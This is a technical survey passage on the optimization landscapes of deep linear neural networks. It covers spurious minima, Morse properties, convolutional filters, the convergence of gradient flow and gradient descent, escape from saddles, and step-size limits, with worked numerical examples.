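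Take two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, with X = diag(1, 4), Y = diag(1.5, 1.1) and λ = 0.4. Setting W_1 = (0, 0.5) and W_2 = (0, 0.5)ᵀ gives a critical point with loss 1.23, at which the network has learned only the second direction. Move the first entry of W_2 to a and the first entry of W_1 to b. To second order, the loss changes by

2.2a² + 0.325b² − 1.5ab,

which is positive unless a = b = 0, because 1.5² is less than 4 · 2.2 · 0.325. The loss also curves upward in the other two weights, so the point is a local minimum. It is spurious, since learning the first direction instead, with both first entries equal to √1.1 and the others zero, gives a loss of 1.125.

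A wider hidden layer prevents this. For a given Z, the smallest possible penalty in a two-layer network is λ times the sum of the singular values of Z. So if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, minimizing the penalized loss is equivalent to minimizing a convex function of Z. A critical point is a global minimum of that function if no singular value of ∇F(Z) exceeds λ. When the weights leave some hidden direction unused, a singular value above λ would give the Hessian a negative eigenvalue. When they use every hidden direction, the gradient equations force all the singular values of ∇F(Z) to equal λ. This argument works for any data.

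Separate coefficients can create spurious minima at depth two as well. Mehta and colleagues computed an example with three inputs, two hidden units, three outputs and coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 1. It has local minima at two levels, 7.137 and 7.168.

### Two independent properties

A penalty can therefore make a loss Morse and also create spurious minima. A loss can be Morse without being free of spurious minima, and vice versa. The three-weight loss shows most of the combinations of these two properties as λ grows.

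| λ | Critical points | Global minima | Spurious minima | Morse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a surface and three axes | the surface uvw = 1 | none | no |
| between 0 and 0.397 | 9 | the four outer minima | the origin | yes |
| about 0.397 | 9 | the origin and the four outer minima | none | yes |
| between 0.397 and 0.472 | 9 | the origin | the four outer minima | yes |
| about 0.472 | 5 | the origin | none | no |
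| above 0.472 | 1 | the origin | none | yes |

At λ = 0.397 all five minima have the same loss, so none is spurious, although the critical points are of the same types as at slightly smaller or larger λ. At λ = 0.472 each outer minimum merges with the neighbouring saddle into one degenerate point, which disappears for larger λ. The network with three layers of width two provides the missing combination, a loss that is not Morse and has spurious minima. At λ = 0.1 its spurious minima at 0.735 form continuous families under rotations of the hidden units.

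## Other losses, bottlenecks and convolutions: where the guarantee holds and where it fails

Classifiers are usually trained with a loss other than the squared loss, often the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is high when the correct answer gets a low score z. In this section, F can be any convex function of the end-to-end matrix Z, and G is again F written as a function of the weights, without a penalty.

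### Differentiable losses without a bottleneck

Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, proved that every local minimum of G is global if F is convex and differentiable and every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. The theorem requires no condition on the data, and it covers the logistic loss and its multiclass version, the cross-entropy loss. A classifier meets the width condition if every hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes.

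The gradient formula for a single layer stays the same, because its derivation used only the first-order change in F. Since F is convex, we only need to show that ∇F(Z) = 0 at every local minimum. Suppose the input dimension is no larger than the output dimension (otherwise we transpose everything), so every layer has at least d_0 units. The proof then has five steps.

1. If W_{p−1}···W_1 has rank d_0, we can cancel it from the gradient equation for W_p, which leaves ∇F(Z) = 0.
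2. Otherwise, let k be the first layer at which W_k···W_1 has rank below d_0. From this layer on, the signals that reach a hidden layer j span fewer than d_0 dimensions. There is therefore a unit vector u_j perpendicular to all of them.
3. For each j from k to p − 1, add a small matrix wu_jᵀ to W_{j+1}, where w is any short vector, chosen separately for each layer. The new term responds only to signals along u_j, and there are none, so Z stays the same. The new weights have the same loss and lie close to the old ones, so they are also a local minimum and all their gradients vanish.
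4. In the gradient equation for W_k, the product W_{k−1}···W_1 has rank d_0 by the choice of k, so we can cancel it. This leaves (W_p···W_{k+1})ᵀ∇F(Z) = 0 for all the perturbed weights.
5. Subtract this equation with the original W_{k+1} from the one with W_{k+1} + wu_kᵀ. The difference shows that (W_p···W_{k+2}w)ᵀ∇F(Z) = 0 for every w, so W_{k+1} drops out of the equation. Repeating this removes the remaining layers one by one, until only ∇F(Z) = 0 is left.

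The proof doesn't use second derivatives, so non-strict saddles cause no difficulty. For the three-weight network at the origin, the third step gives the same kind of perturbation we used earlier to show that the origin is a saddle.

For smooth convex losses and a single output, Trager and colleagues prove the stronger result that every critical point with Z ≠ 0 is a global minimum. Sublevel regions are also connected for these losses when every hidden layer is strictly wider than the smaller of the input and output, because the shorter proof of this uses only the convexity of F.

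The theorem does not guarantee that a minimum exists. The two-weight network with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−vw)) has only one critical point, the origin, which is a saddle of index 1 at level log 2. The loss approaches zero as vw grows but never reaches it. Below log 2 the sublevel region has two pieces, as with the squared loss, but both extend to infinity and neither contains a minimum. The alternating count of critical points is therefore −1 instead of 1.

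### Kinks and non-convex losses

Laurent and von Brecht show with an example that F has to be differentiable. Take one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, and let

F(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1.

This function is convex, and its lowest value is −1, at x = 0 and y ≥ 1. Let W_1 = s and W_2 = (a, b)ᵀ, so the outputs are x = sa and y = sb. At s = 0, a = 1, b = 0 the loss is 0. Nearby, the loss equals a|s| − bs, which is never negative because a is larger than |b|, so the point is a spurious minimum. To lower the loss, the output would have to move in a direction less than 45 degrees from the positive y-axis, but small changes to the weights can only move it along lines close to the x-axis.

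The proof fails at the third step. Changing b does not change the product while s = 0. If F had a gradient (g, h) at the origin, the derivative with respect to s would be g + bh, and it could vanish for every small b only if g = h = 0. At the kink, however, F has a whole range of slopes, (g, −1) with g between −1 and 1, and for each b the slope with g = b satisfies the equation. (Laurent and von Brecht give the second component as 0, but then the origin would be a global minimum of F.)

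Smoothing the kink turns the minimum into a saddle that is hard to notice. If √(x² + η²) − η replaces |x|, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of about 1/η and another of about −η. For η = 0.01, the upward curvature is about 100 and the downward curvature is only about 0.01.

A second hidden unit removes the problem without smoothing. If W_1 is not zero, small changes to W_2 produce every nearby output. If W_1 is zero, a tiny change makes W_2 invertible without changing the product, and then small changes to W_1 produce every nearby output.

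The guarantee can also fail when F is not convex. For F(x, y) = x² − y², the loss of the network with one hidden unit is s²(a² − b²), which has a local minimum at the same weights even though F has a saddle at the origin and no lower bound. If F is differentiable but not convex, Laurent and von Brecht's argument shows only that ∇F(Z) = 0 at every local minimum of the loss.

### Depth adds no spurious minima

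Zhang reduced networks with a bottleneck to the two-layer case. As in the proof for squared loss, we split the network at its narrowest layer j, of width d, into A = W_p···W_{j+1} and B = W_j···W_1. With B fixed, the later layers form a network without a bottleneck, so by Laurent and von Brecht's theorem, A minimizes the loss for that B at any local minimum. Likewise, B minimizes the loss for that A. The earlier argument that A and B both have rank d at a spurious minimum therefore works for any differentiable convex F.

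So W_{p−1}···W_{j+1} also has rank d, and small changes to W_p alone can produce any small change in A. Likewise, small changes to W_1 alone can produce any small change in B. The pair (A, B) is therefore a spurious minimum of the two-layer network with d hidden units. Conversely, we can factor any spurious minimum of the two-layer network into a spurious minimum of the deep network. So for a given loss and data set, the deep network has spurious minima exactly when the two-layer network does.

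Zhang extends this to sums of several chains of layers. For example, two parallel chains with bottlenecks of width one behave like a two-layer network with two hidden units. With two inputs and two outputs, they have no spurious minima for any differentiable convex loss. Zhang leaves open which losses other than the squared loss rule out spurious minima when there is a bottleneck.

### Two sources of critical points

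The maps that a network can compute are the matrices of rank at most d. Trager and colleagues call a critical point of G pure if Z is a critical point of F restricted to this set. The other critical points come only from the way the weights factor Z. Trager and colleagues call these points spurious, but they do not mean spurious minima.

The earlier example with X = I and Y = diag(2, 1) has critical points of both kinds. With two hidden units, W_1 = diag(2, 0) and W_2 = diag(1, 0) form a critical point. If we replace W_2 by the identity, Z is still diag(2, 0), but the gradient with respect to W_1 becomes diag(0, −1). The first point is therefore critical only because of how Z is factored. With one hidden unit, every factorization of diag(2, 0) is critical, because no small move among the rank-one matrices lowers F at first order.

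For a smooth convex F, Trager and colleagues prove that every critical point created only by the factorization is a saddle, unless ∇F(Z) = 0. Z must therefore have rank d at any spurious minimum, and G has spurious minima exactly when F has them on the set of maps the network can compute.

Without a bottleneck, the product of the weight matrices can be any matrix of the right size, and a convex function F on the space of all such matrices has no spurious minima. A bottleneck makes the set of possible products nonconvex, so the convexity of F no longer rules out spurious minima. The squared loss still has none, but for a different reason.

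### What is special about squared distance

If X is the identity, the squared loss is half the squared distance from Z to Z⋆. When the singular values of Z⋆ are positive and all different, Trager and colleagues find that the loss has (m choose d) critical points on the matrices of rank d, where m is the smaller of the input and output sizes. These points have the same indices as the critical planes of the linear autoencoder, so only one is a minimum. Any other X of full rank gives the same result, because multiplying Z by an invertible matrix does not change its rank.

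Comparing a circle with an ellipse shows what is unusual about the ordinary distance on matrices of bounded rank. The distance from a fixed point to a circle has one minimum and one maximum, unless the fixed point is the centre. For an ellipse, the distance from a point near the centre has two minima and two maxima, while the distance from a point far away has one of each. The curve that separates these two cases is called a caustic. For a circle, the caustic shrinks to the centre. For matrices of bounded rank with the ordinary distance, it shrinks to the targets with repeated singular values. Those targets are too few to divide the space into separate regions, so almost all targets give the same pattern of critical points. Most other quadratic losses behave like the ellipse.

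Two-by-two matrices are enough to see this. Keep Y = diag(2, 1) and one hidden unit, but multiply the squared errors of the two off-diagonal entries by c. Near diag(0, 1), a rank-one matrix with off-diagonal entries x and y has xy as its upper left entry, to second order. The loss changes by

(c/2)(x² + y²) − 2xy,

plus a positive term for the lower right entry. For c = 1 this is the usual saddle. For c > 2 the expression is positive unless x = y = 0, so diag(0, 1) is a spurious minimum with loss 2, while diag(2, 0) has loss 0.5. The rotation that Lejay and colleagues use to leave diag(0, 1) no longer helps. At a small angle θ it lowers the loss by about 1.5θ² for c = 1, but raises it by about 3.5θ² for c = 3.

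For c = 3, two saddles of index 1 lie just above the spurious minimum, at level 2.0625. The original saddle contributed −1 to the Euler characteristic count. The new minimum and the two new saddles contribute 1 − 2 = −1, so the total is unchanged.

Trager and colleagues tested the 3 × 3 case with one hidden unit. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew a random target and a random 9 × 9 matrix that mixes the nine entries of the error before squaring. The loss is still a convex quadratic function of Z, but the equations for its critical points on the rank-one matrices have 39 complex solutions instead of three. The number of real solutions varied between runs.

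| Local minima | Runs | Real critical points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 3, 5 or 7 |
| 2 | 1,005 | 5, 7 or 9 |
| 3 | 365 | 7, 9 or 11 |
| 4 | 33 | 9, 11 or 13 |

More than one local minimum appeared in 1,403 runs (70 per cent). By Zhang's reduction, deeper networks with a one-unit bottleneck have the same problem. The number of critical points was odd in every run, as Morse theory predicts. With the ordinary distance, the three critical points have indices 0, 1 and 2, so the alternating count is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. This total is the same for every such distance.

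*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) uses the squared-loss classification to compare three ways of making a network respect a symmetry of its data. Building the symmetry into the network and adding transformed copies of the data give the same critical points on the set of computable maps, while adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry gives more.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) replace the chain of matrices with a tree in which each node can combine several inputs through a function that is linear in each of them. Assuming that the network can represent the target exactly, they prove for the squared loss that every local minimum satisfying a minimum-norm condition is global. This condition generalizes the balance between layers that weight decay produces. They checked the theorem in the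 proof assistant Lean. Learning can still be hard, because these networks have very flat saddles. If the target is the parity of n bits, the loss near one such saddle falls only at order n/2 or higher.

### Convolutions: the layers are no longer free

A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Its weight matrix therefore repeats the filter's weights along its diagonals and is zero everywhere else. In 1989 Baldi asked whether linear networks with restricted connections can have spurious minima. In *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2022), Kohn, Merkh and colleagues note that the question seems to have stayed open, and they show that linear convolutional networks can have such minima.

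Their smallest example has three inputs, two filters of size two and one output:

W_1 = [a, b, 0; 0, a, b],  W_2 = [c, d],  Z = [ac, ad + bc, bd].

The entries of Z are the coefficients of the polynomial (ax + b)(cx + d). The network can therefore compute Z = [A, B, C] exactly when Ax² + Bx + C splits into two real linear factors, which means that

B² ≥ 4AC.

This set has the same dimension as the space of all possible Z, but it excludes a double cone. The layer widths are 3, 2 and 1, so there is no bottleneck. If the layers were fully connected, every critical point with Z ≠ 0 would be a global minimum.

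Suppose X is the identity and the target is Z⋆ = [3, 0, 2]. The target's polynomial, 3x² + 2, has no real roots, so the network cannot reach the target. It can compute 3x_1 or 2x_3, where x_i is the i-th input, but it cannot compute their sum without also adding a nonzero multiple of x_2. Solving the gradient equations for the squared loss gives all the critical points.

| Z | Loss | Index | Weights |
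|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 0, 0] | 2 | 0 | two curves |
| [0, 0, 2] | 4.5 | 0 | two curves |
| [1/3, ±4/3, 4/3] | 4.67 | 1 | four curves |
| [0, 0, 0] | 6.5 | 2 | the origin |

The second row is a spurious minimum. With b = d = √2, moving a and c away from zero changes the loss by a² − ac + c² to second order, which is positive unless a = c = 0.

This loss is Morse–Bott because the curvature is zero only along the curves traced by rescaling the two filters. Two pieces of the sublevel region appear at level 2 and two more at 4.5. At 4.67 four bridges join the four pieces into a ring, and at 6.5 the origin fills in the ring. The Euler characteristic is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, as it should be for the whole weight space. Morse theory thus describes this landscape correctly even though it has spurious minima.

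For convolutional networks, the scaling of the data also matters. If we divide the second input by √2 in the training data and keep the same target, the squared error in the middle entry of Z counts half as much, and the point [0, 0, 2] becomes a saddle. Kohn and colleagues show that with this scaling, the loss has one minimum and one saddle for almost every target outside the computable set. They also ran gradient descent on 500 random targets, from 50 starting points each. It reached more than one solution for 4.2 per cent of the targets with the ordinary distance, and for none of them with the rescaled distance.

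The spurious minima discussed so far come from the shape of the computable set, but they can also occur when the network can compute every filter of the right size. A filter of size k corresponds to a polynomial of degree k − 1, so filters of even size give polynomials of odd degree, which always have a real root. Kohn and colleagues deduce that, if filters move one position at a time, the network can compute every filter of the combined size exactly when at most one of its own filters has even size.

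Filters of size two and three meet this condition, because every real cubic is a linear factor times a quadratic one. Kohn and colleagues take the target (x + 1)(x² + 1/10) and minimize the sum of the squared coefficient errors. The global minimum is zero, but they also find a local minimum near

(x + 0.058) · (x + 0.058)(x + 0.884),

where the error is about 0.009. The first factor belongs to one layer and the other two to the other layer.

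This critical point exists only because of the factorization. In a fully connected network it would be a saddle, because a slight change to the weights could leave Z fixed and reach a point where the gradient is not zero. But a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many factorizations of the required kind, apart from rescaling. Rescaling keeps a critical point critical, so the perturbation in Laurent and von Brecht's third step is not available.

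If two layers have no common factor, small changes to both can produce every small change in their product. Kohn and colleagues conclude from this that for a smooth convex loss, every critical point that is not a global minimum has two layers with a common factor.

How a network splits its filters across layers therefore affects training. Networks with filter sizes (4, 2) and (3, 2, 2) can compute the same maps. Kohn and colleagues trained both on random data. For targets with two real and two complex roots, which both networks can represent, gradient descent stopped at a suboptimal solution in 13 to 17 per cent of runs with two layers and in 38 to 55 per cent with three, depending on the type of starting point.

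The number of positions a filter moves at a time is called its stride. With a stride greater than one, the computable set usually loses dimensions, as *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2023) describes. For example, if a filter of size three moves two positions at a time and a filter of size two follows, the five entries A to E of the combined filter must satisfy AD² + B²E = BCD.

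For the squared loss with enough generic data, *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) states that if all strides before the last layer are greater than one, every critical point either computes the zero map or is pure. Gradient flow reaches a pure critical point from almost every starting point. Larger strides therefore remove the kind of spurious minimum found with filters of size two and three, except possibly at the zero map. The loss can still have spurious minima on the set of maps the network can compute.

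## Gradient descent at work: from a good landscape to actual convergence

A descent method can fail even when the loss has no spurious minima. The weights can diverge to infinity, as they do under gradient flow for the two-weight network with the logistic loss, or the method can converge to a saddle. For example, every minimum of the loss ½(1 − vw)² is global, but gradient flow started on the line v = −w converges to the origin, a saddle with loss ½.

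So we must also show that descent converges to a critical point and that this point is a global minimum. With squared loss and inputs that span the input space, gradient flow converges to a critical point at any depth. For two layers, proofs also show that this point is a global minimum for almost every start (all starts outside a set of zero volume). For deeper networks, convergence to a global minimum from almost every start is only partly proved.

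### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow moves each W_k at a rate equal to minus the gradient with respect to W_k. Multiply the gradient formula for W_{k+1} on the left by W_{k+1}ᵀ and the formula for W_k on the right by W_kᵀ. The results agree, so

W_{k+1}ᵀ(dW_{k+1}/dt) = (dW_k/dt)W_kᵀ.

Adding each side to its transpose shows that W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} and W_kW_kᵀ change at the same rate. The difference between neighbouring layers,

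C_k = W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ,

is therefore constant in time. Taking traces shows that ‖W_i‖² − ‖W_j‖² is constant too, for any two layers i and j. The weights are called balanced if every C_k is zero.

In the two-weight network the conserved quantity is w² − v². Lejay and colleagues point out that trajectories therefore follow hyperbolas and cross the curves of constant loss at right angles. A trajectory can reach the origin only if v² = w² from the start. The flow moves away from the origin on the line v = w, so only trajectories that start on the line v = −w can reach it. Because the sum v + w never changes sign along a trajectory, this line separates the starting points that lead to the positive branch of minima from those that lead to the negative one.

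### Why the weights settle down

The conserved differences keep the weights bounded. With two weights this follows from the identity

(v² + w²)² = (v² − w²)² + 4(vw)².

The first term on the right is constant, and the second is bounded because the loss never rises.

Chitour and colleagues extended this argument to matrices. Replacing W_1W_1ᵀ with W_2ᵀW_2 − C_1 in ZZᵀ = W_p···W_1W_1ᵀ···W_pᵀ, then eliminating the next layers in the same way, gives (W_pW_pᵀ)ᵖ plus terms of lower degree in the weights. If the weights grew without limit, the leading term would outgrow the rest and Z would grow too. But the loss never rises, so Z stays bounded when X has rank d_0, and so do the weights. The rescalings that make the sublevel regions unbounded change C_k, which the flow conserves, so the flow cannot follow them.

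A bounded trajectory might still never settle. For some smooth functions, gradient flow spirals towards a circle of critical points without converging to any of them. A theorem of the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz rules this out for analytic functions, which include all polynomials. Near a critical point with value c, such a function f satisfies

|f − c|^θ ≤ K‖∇f‖

for some constants K and θ < 1. While f is above c, the quantity (f − c)^(1−θ) therefore falls at a rate of at least (1 − θ)/K times the speed of the trajectory. Since it cannot fall below zero, the remaining path has finite length, and the trajectory converges to a single point.

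Chitour and colleagues used this theorem to prove that gradient flow converges to a critical point at any depth. *Learning deep linear neural networks*, by Bah, Rauhut, Terstiege and Westdickenberg, removed their conditions on the layer widths, so the result also covers networks with bottlenecks. The result requires only that XXᵀ is invertible.

### Why almost every start avoids strict saddles

Suppose the loss at a saddle has negative curvature −a in some direction. A small displacement in that direction grows like e^(at) under gradient flow, and each gradient descent step of size η multiplies it by 1 + ηa. To converge to the saddle, a trajectory must keep this displacement almost perfectly cancelled. That confines it to a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, and therefore zero volume. Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht turned this argument into a theorem about gradient descent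 in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016).

Applying the idea to linear networks takes some care because the saddles form continuous families, as Liao, Chitour and Couillet point out in *Almost Global Convergence to Global Minima for Gradient Descent*, an early preprint. Each saddle may attract only a set of zero volume, but uncountably many such sets can fill the whole space, just as parallel lines fill a plane. We can avoid this problem by covering the saddles with countably many small neighbourhoods. In each one, the starting points from which descent never leaves lie on a single surface of zero volume, and countably many such surfaces together have zero volume.

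The 2016 theorem also assumes bounded curvature, which the loss of a deep linear network does not have. *Learning deep linear neural networks* avoids this problem by proving a version for gradient flow. All saddles of a two-layer network are strict, so gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point.

Chitour and colleagues had proved this earlier under stronger conditions on the data and the layer widths. Their proof uses the Morse–Bott property, which ensures that the starting points attracted to a family of saddles form a smooth surface. The dimension of this surface is the dimension of the weight space minus the index. In the two-weight network, the index is 1 and the surface is the line v = −w.

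A surface must have codimension 1 to divide the space in two. When the hidden layer is strictly wider than the output, Liao and colleagues find at least two negative eigenvalues at every saddle. The starting points that lead to global minima therefore form a connected set, as do the minima themselves.

### Why non-strict saddles need another argument

At a non-strict saddle, there may be no direction in which small displacements grow exponentially. For example, the function x³ + y² has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where the Hessian eigenvalues are 0 and 2. The origin is not a minimum, because the function decreases towards negative x, but gradient flow converges to it from every starting point with x ≥ 0, which is half the plane.

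With three or more layers, the origin is a non-strict saddle, so general theorems about strict saddles no longer guarantee convergence to a global minimum. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024), by Cohen and Razin, describes non-strict saddles as an obstacle for this reason.

In an early preprint, Chitour, Liao and Couillet state that almost every starting point leads to a global minimum at any depth, but they sketch the proof only for one hidden layer and refer to an extended version for the rest. In the later version, they prove the result for one hidden layer and present the general statement as the "overfitting conjecture". They attribute this to the saddles without negative eigenvalues.

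For deeper networks, *Learning deep linear neural networks* proves a weaker result. For almost every starting point, the limit is the best end-to-end matrix of its own rank, but that rank may be too low. With X = I and Y = diag(2, 1), this result excludes the saddles at loss 2 but not the non-strict ones at 0.5 and 2.5.

*Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025) studies the lowest-order terms of the loss at a non-strict saddle. These terms form a polynomial P, which is restricted to the unit sphere of directions. As a trajectory nears the saddle, its direction moves approximately downhill with respect to P on this sphere. If P has only isolated critical points on the sphere, and each one where P ≥ 0 has a downhill direction along the sphere, then almost all trajectories turn towards directions where P is negative and leave the saddle.

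At the origin of the three-weight network, the leading term of the loss is P = −uvw. On the sphere, P is a Morse function with four minima, six saddles and four maxima, and 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 is the sphere's Euler characteristic. The minima lie in the four octants where the loss falls, and the saddles lie on the six half-axes where the four pieces of the sublevel region meet. The minima, saddles and maxima correspond to the vertices, edges and faces of a tetrahedron. Morse theory therefore applies to the leading term even though the Hessian of the loss is zero at the origin.

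With two or more units in a hidden layer, rotating the units produces continuous families of critical points on the sphere, so the theorem no longer applies. The blow-up paper conjectures that the result still holds. Its main application to linear networks is to saddles where the number of zero layers equals the degree of P. For ordinary gradient flow, however, the conserved differences between squared layer norms already rule out convergence to these saddles from almost every starting point. At least two layers, i and j, are zero at such a saddle, so a trajectory can converge to it only if ‖W_i‖ = ‖W_j‖ at the start, and the starting points with this property have zero volume.

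The same argument proves the overfitting conjecture for networks with one unit per layer, at any depth, as long as Z⋆ is not zero. Every saddle then has at least two zero weights. If no two starting weights have the same absolute value, gradient flow cannot end at a saddle and must reach a global minimum.

Saddles where the network has learned some directions are harder to rule out, because none of their layers is zero. In the three-layer example, all three matrices have rank 1 at the non-strict saddles with loss 0.5. C_1 is a difference of two rank-one matrices there, so it has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Starts where both eigenvalues of C_1 have the same sign cannot end at these saddles, and almost all of them reach a global minimum, but this argument does not cover other starts.

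| Gradient flow, squared loss, XXᵀ invertible | Two layers | Three or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| No spurious minima | proved | proved |
| Converges to a critical point from every start | proved | proved |
| Reaches a global minimum from almost every start | proved | proved for one unit per layer (if Z⋆ ≠ 0); conjectured in general as of November 2025 |

In the experiments of Bah and colleagues, balanced and random Gaussian initializations led to the optimal map in networks with 2 to 20 layers, which supports the conjecture. They also tried starting points in two-layer networks from which the trajectory should converge exactly to zero. The computed trajectories first approached zero and then escaped, probably because of rounding errors.

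### How long the escape takes

These theorems do not limit how long a trajectory can linger near a saddle. Take one unit per layer, target 1, and all p weights equal to a small positive number ε. The weights stay equal, and their common value s follows

ds/dt = sᵖ⁻¹(1 − sᵖ).

With two layers, s grows exponentially at first, so leaving the origin takes a time of order ln(1/ε). With three layers the initial growth rate is only s², and the time is of order 1/ε. Integrating the equation from ε = 0.01 until the product of the weights reaches ½ gives these times:

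| Layers | Time for small ε | Time from ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 99 |
| 5 | 1/(3ε³) | about 333,000 |

Reducing ε to 0.0001 doubles the two-layer time but multiplies the three-layer time by about 100. The three-layer network takes this long because it starts near the non-strict saddle. If its three weights start at (1, 0.01, 0.01) instead, the nearest saddle is (1, 0, 0), which is strict, and the product reaches ½ between times 4 and 5.

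Larger random weights do not solve the problem in very deep networks. Shamir proved in 2018 that with one unit per layer and standard random starts, the number of steps gradient descent needs to converge grows exponentially with depth. The gradient with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others. If the weights are standard normal, the average of ln|w| is about −0.635, so in a 50-layer network the product of the other 49 weights typically has size e^(−31), or about 3 · 10⁻¹⁴, and gradient descent hardly moves the weights.

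### Starts with a guaranteed rate

Some initializations avoid saddles completely and give an explicit convergence rate. Chitour and colleagues consider networks whose layers do not widen from the first hidden layer to the output. Because W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} = C_k + W_kW_kᵀ, W_{k+1} has the highest possible rank at all times if C_k has enough positive eigenvalues. If this holds at every hidden layer, W_p···W_2 keeps full row rank. The gradient with respect to W_1 then cannot vanish unless ∇F(Z) does, and the loss falls exponentially to its minimum.

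Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, give a sharper result for two layers. They find conserved numbers a and b, neither of them negative, such that the eigenvalues of W_1ᵀW_1 never drop below a and those of W_2W_2ᵀ never drop below b. The loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients of the two layers, which is at least

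(a + b)‖∇F(Z)‖².

For squared loss with invertible XXᵀ, ‖∇F(Z)‖² is at least 2κ times the excess loss, where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The excess loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2κ(a+b)t).

If C_1 has d_0 negative eigenvalues, a is the smallest of their absolute values; otherwise a is zero. If C_1 has d_p positive eigenvalues, b is the smallest of them; otherwise b is zero. With at least d_0 + d_p hidden units, a random Gaussian initialization makes both a and b positive with probability one.

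If a + b = 0, training can fail to start. With E_ij as before (a single 1, in row i and column j), take W_1 = E_11, W_2 = E_12 and Y = E_22 with X = I. The input reaches only the first hidden unit and the output uses only the second, so W_2W_1 = 0. Both gradients are also zero, so the loss stays at ½. Here C_1 has eigenvalues 1 and −1, one fewer of each sign than a two-dimensional input and output require.

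For deeper networks, Arora, Cohen, Golowich and Hu (2018) proved that gradient descent converges exponentially if its steps are small enough. They assume whitened data (XXᵀ is the identity, up to normalization) and no bottleneck. The initial weights must be approximately balanced, and their loss must be lower than that of every end-to-end matrix of less than full rank. With Y = diag(2, 1), the initial loss must therefore be below 0.5, the loss at the lowest saddles.

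For gradient flow, starting below every saddle is enough for convergence to a global minimum, because the loss never rises. Balance provides the rate. Suppose the layers are exactly balanced and there are no more outputs than inputs. The distance from Z to Z⋆ never grows, so the smallest singular value of Z stays above

c = σ_min(Z⋆) − ‖Z(0) − Z⋆‖,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. Balanced layers share the singular values of Z equally, so those of W_p···W_2 stay above c^((p−1)/p). The excess loss then falls at least as fast as exp(−2c^(2(p−1)/p)t). Without balance the gradient can be much smaller at the same loss, because one layer can be nearly singular while another compensates.

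### One direction at a time

A network that starts with small, balanced weights learns the directions of the data from strongest to weakest. For example, if X = I, Y = diag(2, 1) and every layer starts at 0.01 times the identity, the weights stay diagonal, so each direction behaves like a network with one unit per layer and a target of 2 or 1. The table shows when each output reaches half its target.

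| Layers | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 99 |

With three layers, the loss starts near 2.5, drops to about 0.5 when the network learns the stronger direction, and stays there until it learns the weaker one. At t = 75 the loss is within 0.0001 of 0.5. The trajectory therefore passes close to one non-strict saddle after another without converging to any. With two layers the stages overlap more, and the loss is already 0.45 at t = 3.2.

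Wendin and Altafini survey this pattern, which researchers call incremental or saddle-to-saddle learning. A network initialized far from the origin instead learns all directions together, and usually faster. If training from a small initialization stops early, the result is close to a low-rank matrix that contains only the strongest directions.

### When the steps are too large

Gradient descent takes finite steps, and large steps can prevent convergence even though every minimum is global. At a minimum of the two-weight loss, the curvature across the hyperbola vw = 1 is v² + w². A step of size η multiplies a small error there by 1 − η(v² + w²), so the minimum is stable only if

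η(v² + w²) < 2.

The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where v² + w² = 2. If η is above 1, no minimum is stable.

With η = 1.2 and equal positive weights, gradient descent can alternate forever between 1.140 and 0.731, where the loss is 0.045 and 0.108 respectively. This cycle attracts nearby starting points, including those with slightly unequal weights, because each step multiplies v² − w² by 1 − η²(1 − vw)², which is between 0 and 1 on the cycle.

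Smaller steps can fail near a sharper minimum. At (10, 0.1) the curvature is about 100, so η must be below 0.02. If gradient descent starts at (10, 0.099), where the loss is only 0.00005, and uses η = 0.1, the error changes sign and grows about ninefold in each of the first three steps. After five steps the loss exceeds one million.

No single step size works for every starting point, because the curvature has no upper limit. A bound on the whole trajectory solves this problem, and Liao and colleagues note that such a bound follows from the starting weights. For two-layer networks, Zhang and Peyré prove convergence for an explicit interval of step sizes that depends on the smoothness of F, the initial loss and the conserved lower bounds.

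### The 2026 runs

Lejay and colleagues tested how gradient descent behaves relative to the critical thalweg, the set of matrices PZ⋆ that contains every critical end-to-end matrix. They trained two-layer networks and drew the entries of the input matrix X from uniform, normal, Poisson and gamma distributions. The targets were the inputs plus Gaussian noise. Each run took 2,000 steps, and they averaged the measurements over the last 20 steps and over 50 repetitions.

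They give the layer sizes as 300 inputs, 200 hidden units and 250 outputs, with X of size 300 × 250. These sizes are inconsistent, because each row of X is one example in their convention, which implies 250 inputs rather than 300. The targets are X plus noise, so the network should also have as many outputs as inputs. They do not state the step size either, so the runs are hard to reproduce.

| Input distribution | Relative size of predictions, ρ | Cosine of the angle to the targets | ρ² | Loss | Gradient norms of the two layers |
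|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 2,400 | 42 and 50 |
| Normal | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 18,000 | 32 and 27 |
| Poisson | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 18,000 | 32 and 22 |
| Gamma | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 18,000 | 28 and 20 |

The values of ρ and the cosine agree to two decimal places, as they should on the thalweg. More direct measures, such as how close the fitted P is to a projection, also show that the trajectories ended near the thalweg. Lejay and colleagues report that the loss kept falling there, though more slowly, and that no run reached a critical point other than a minimum.

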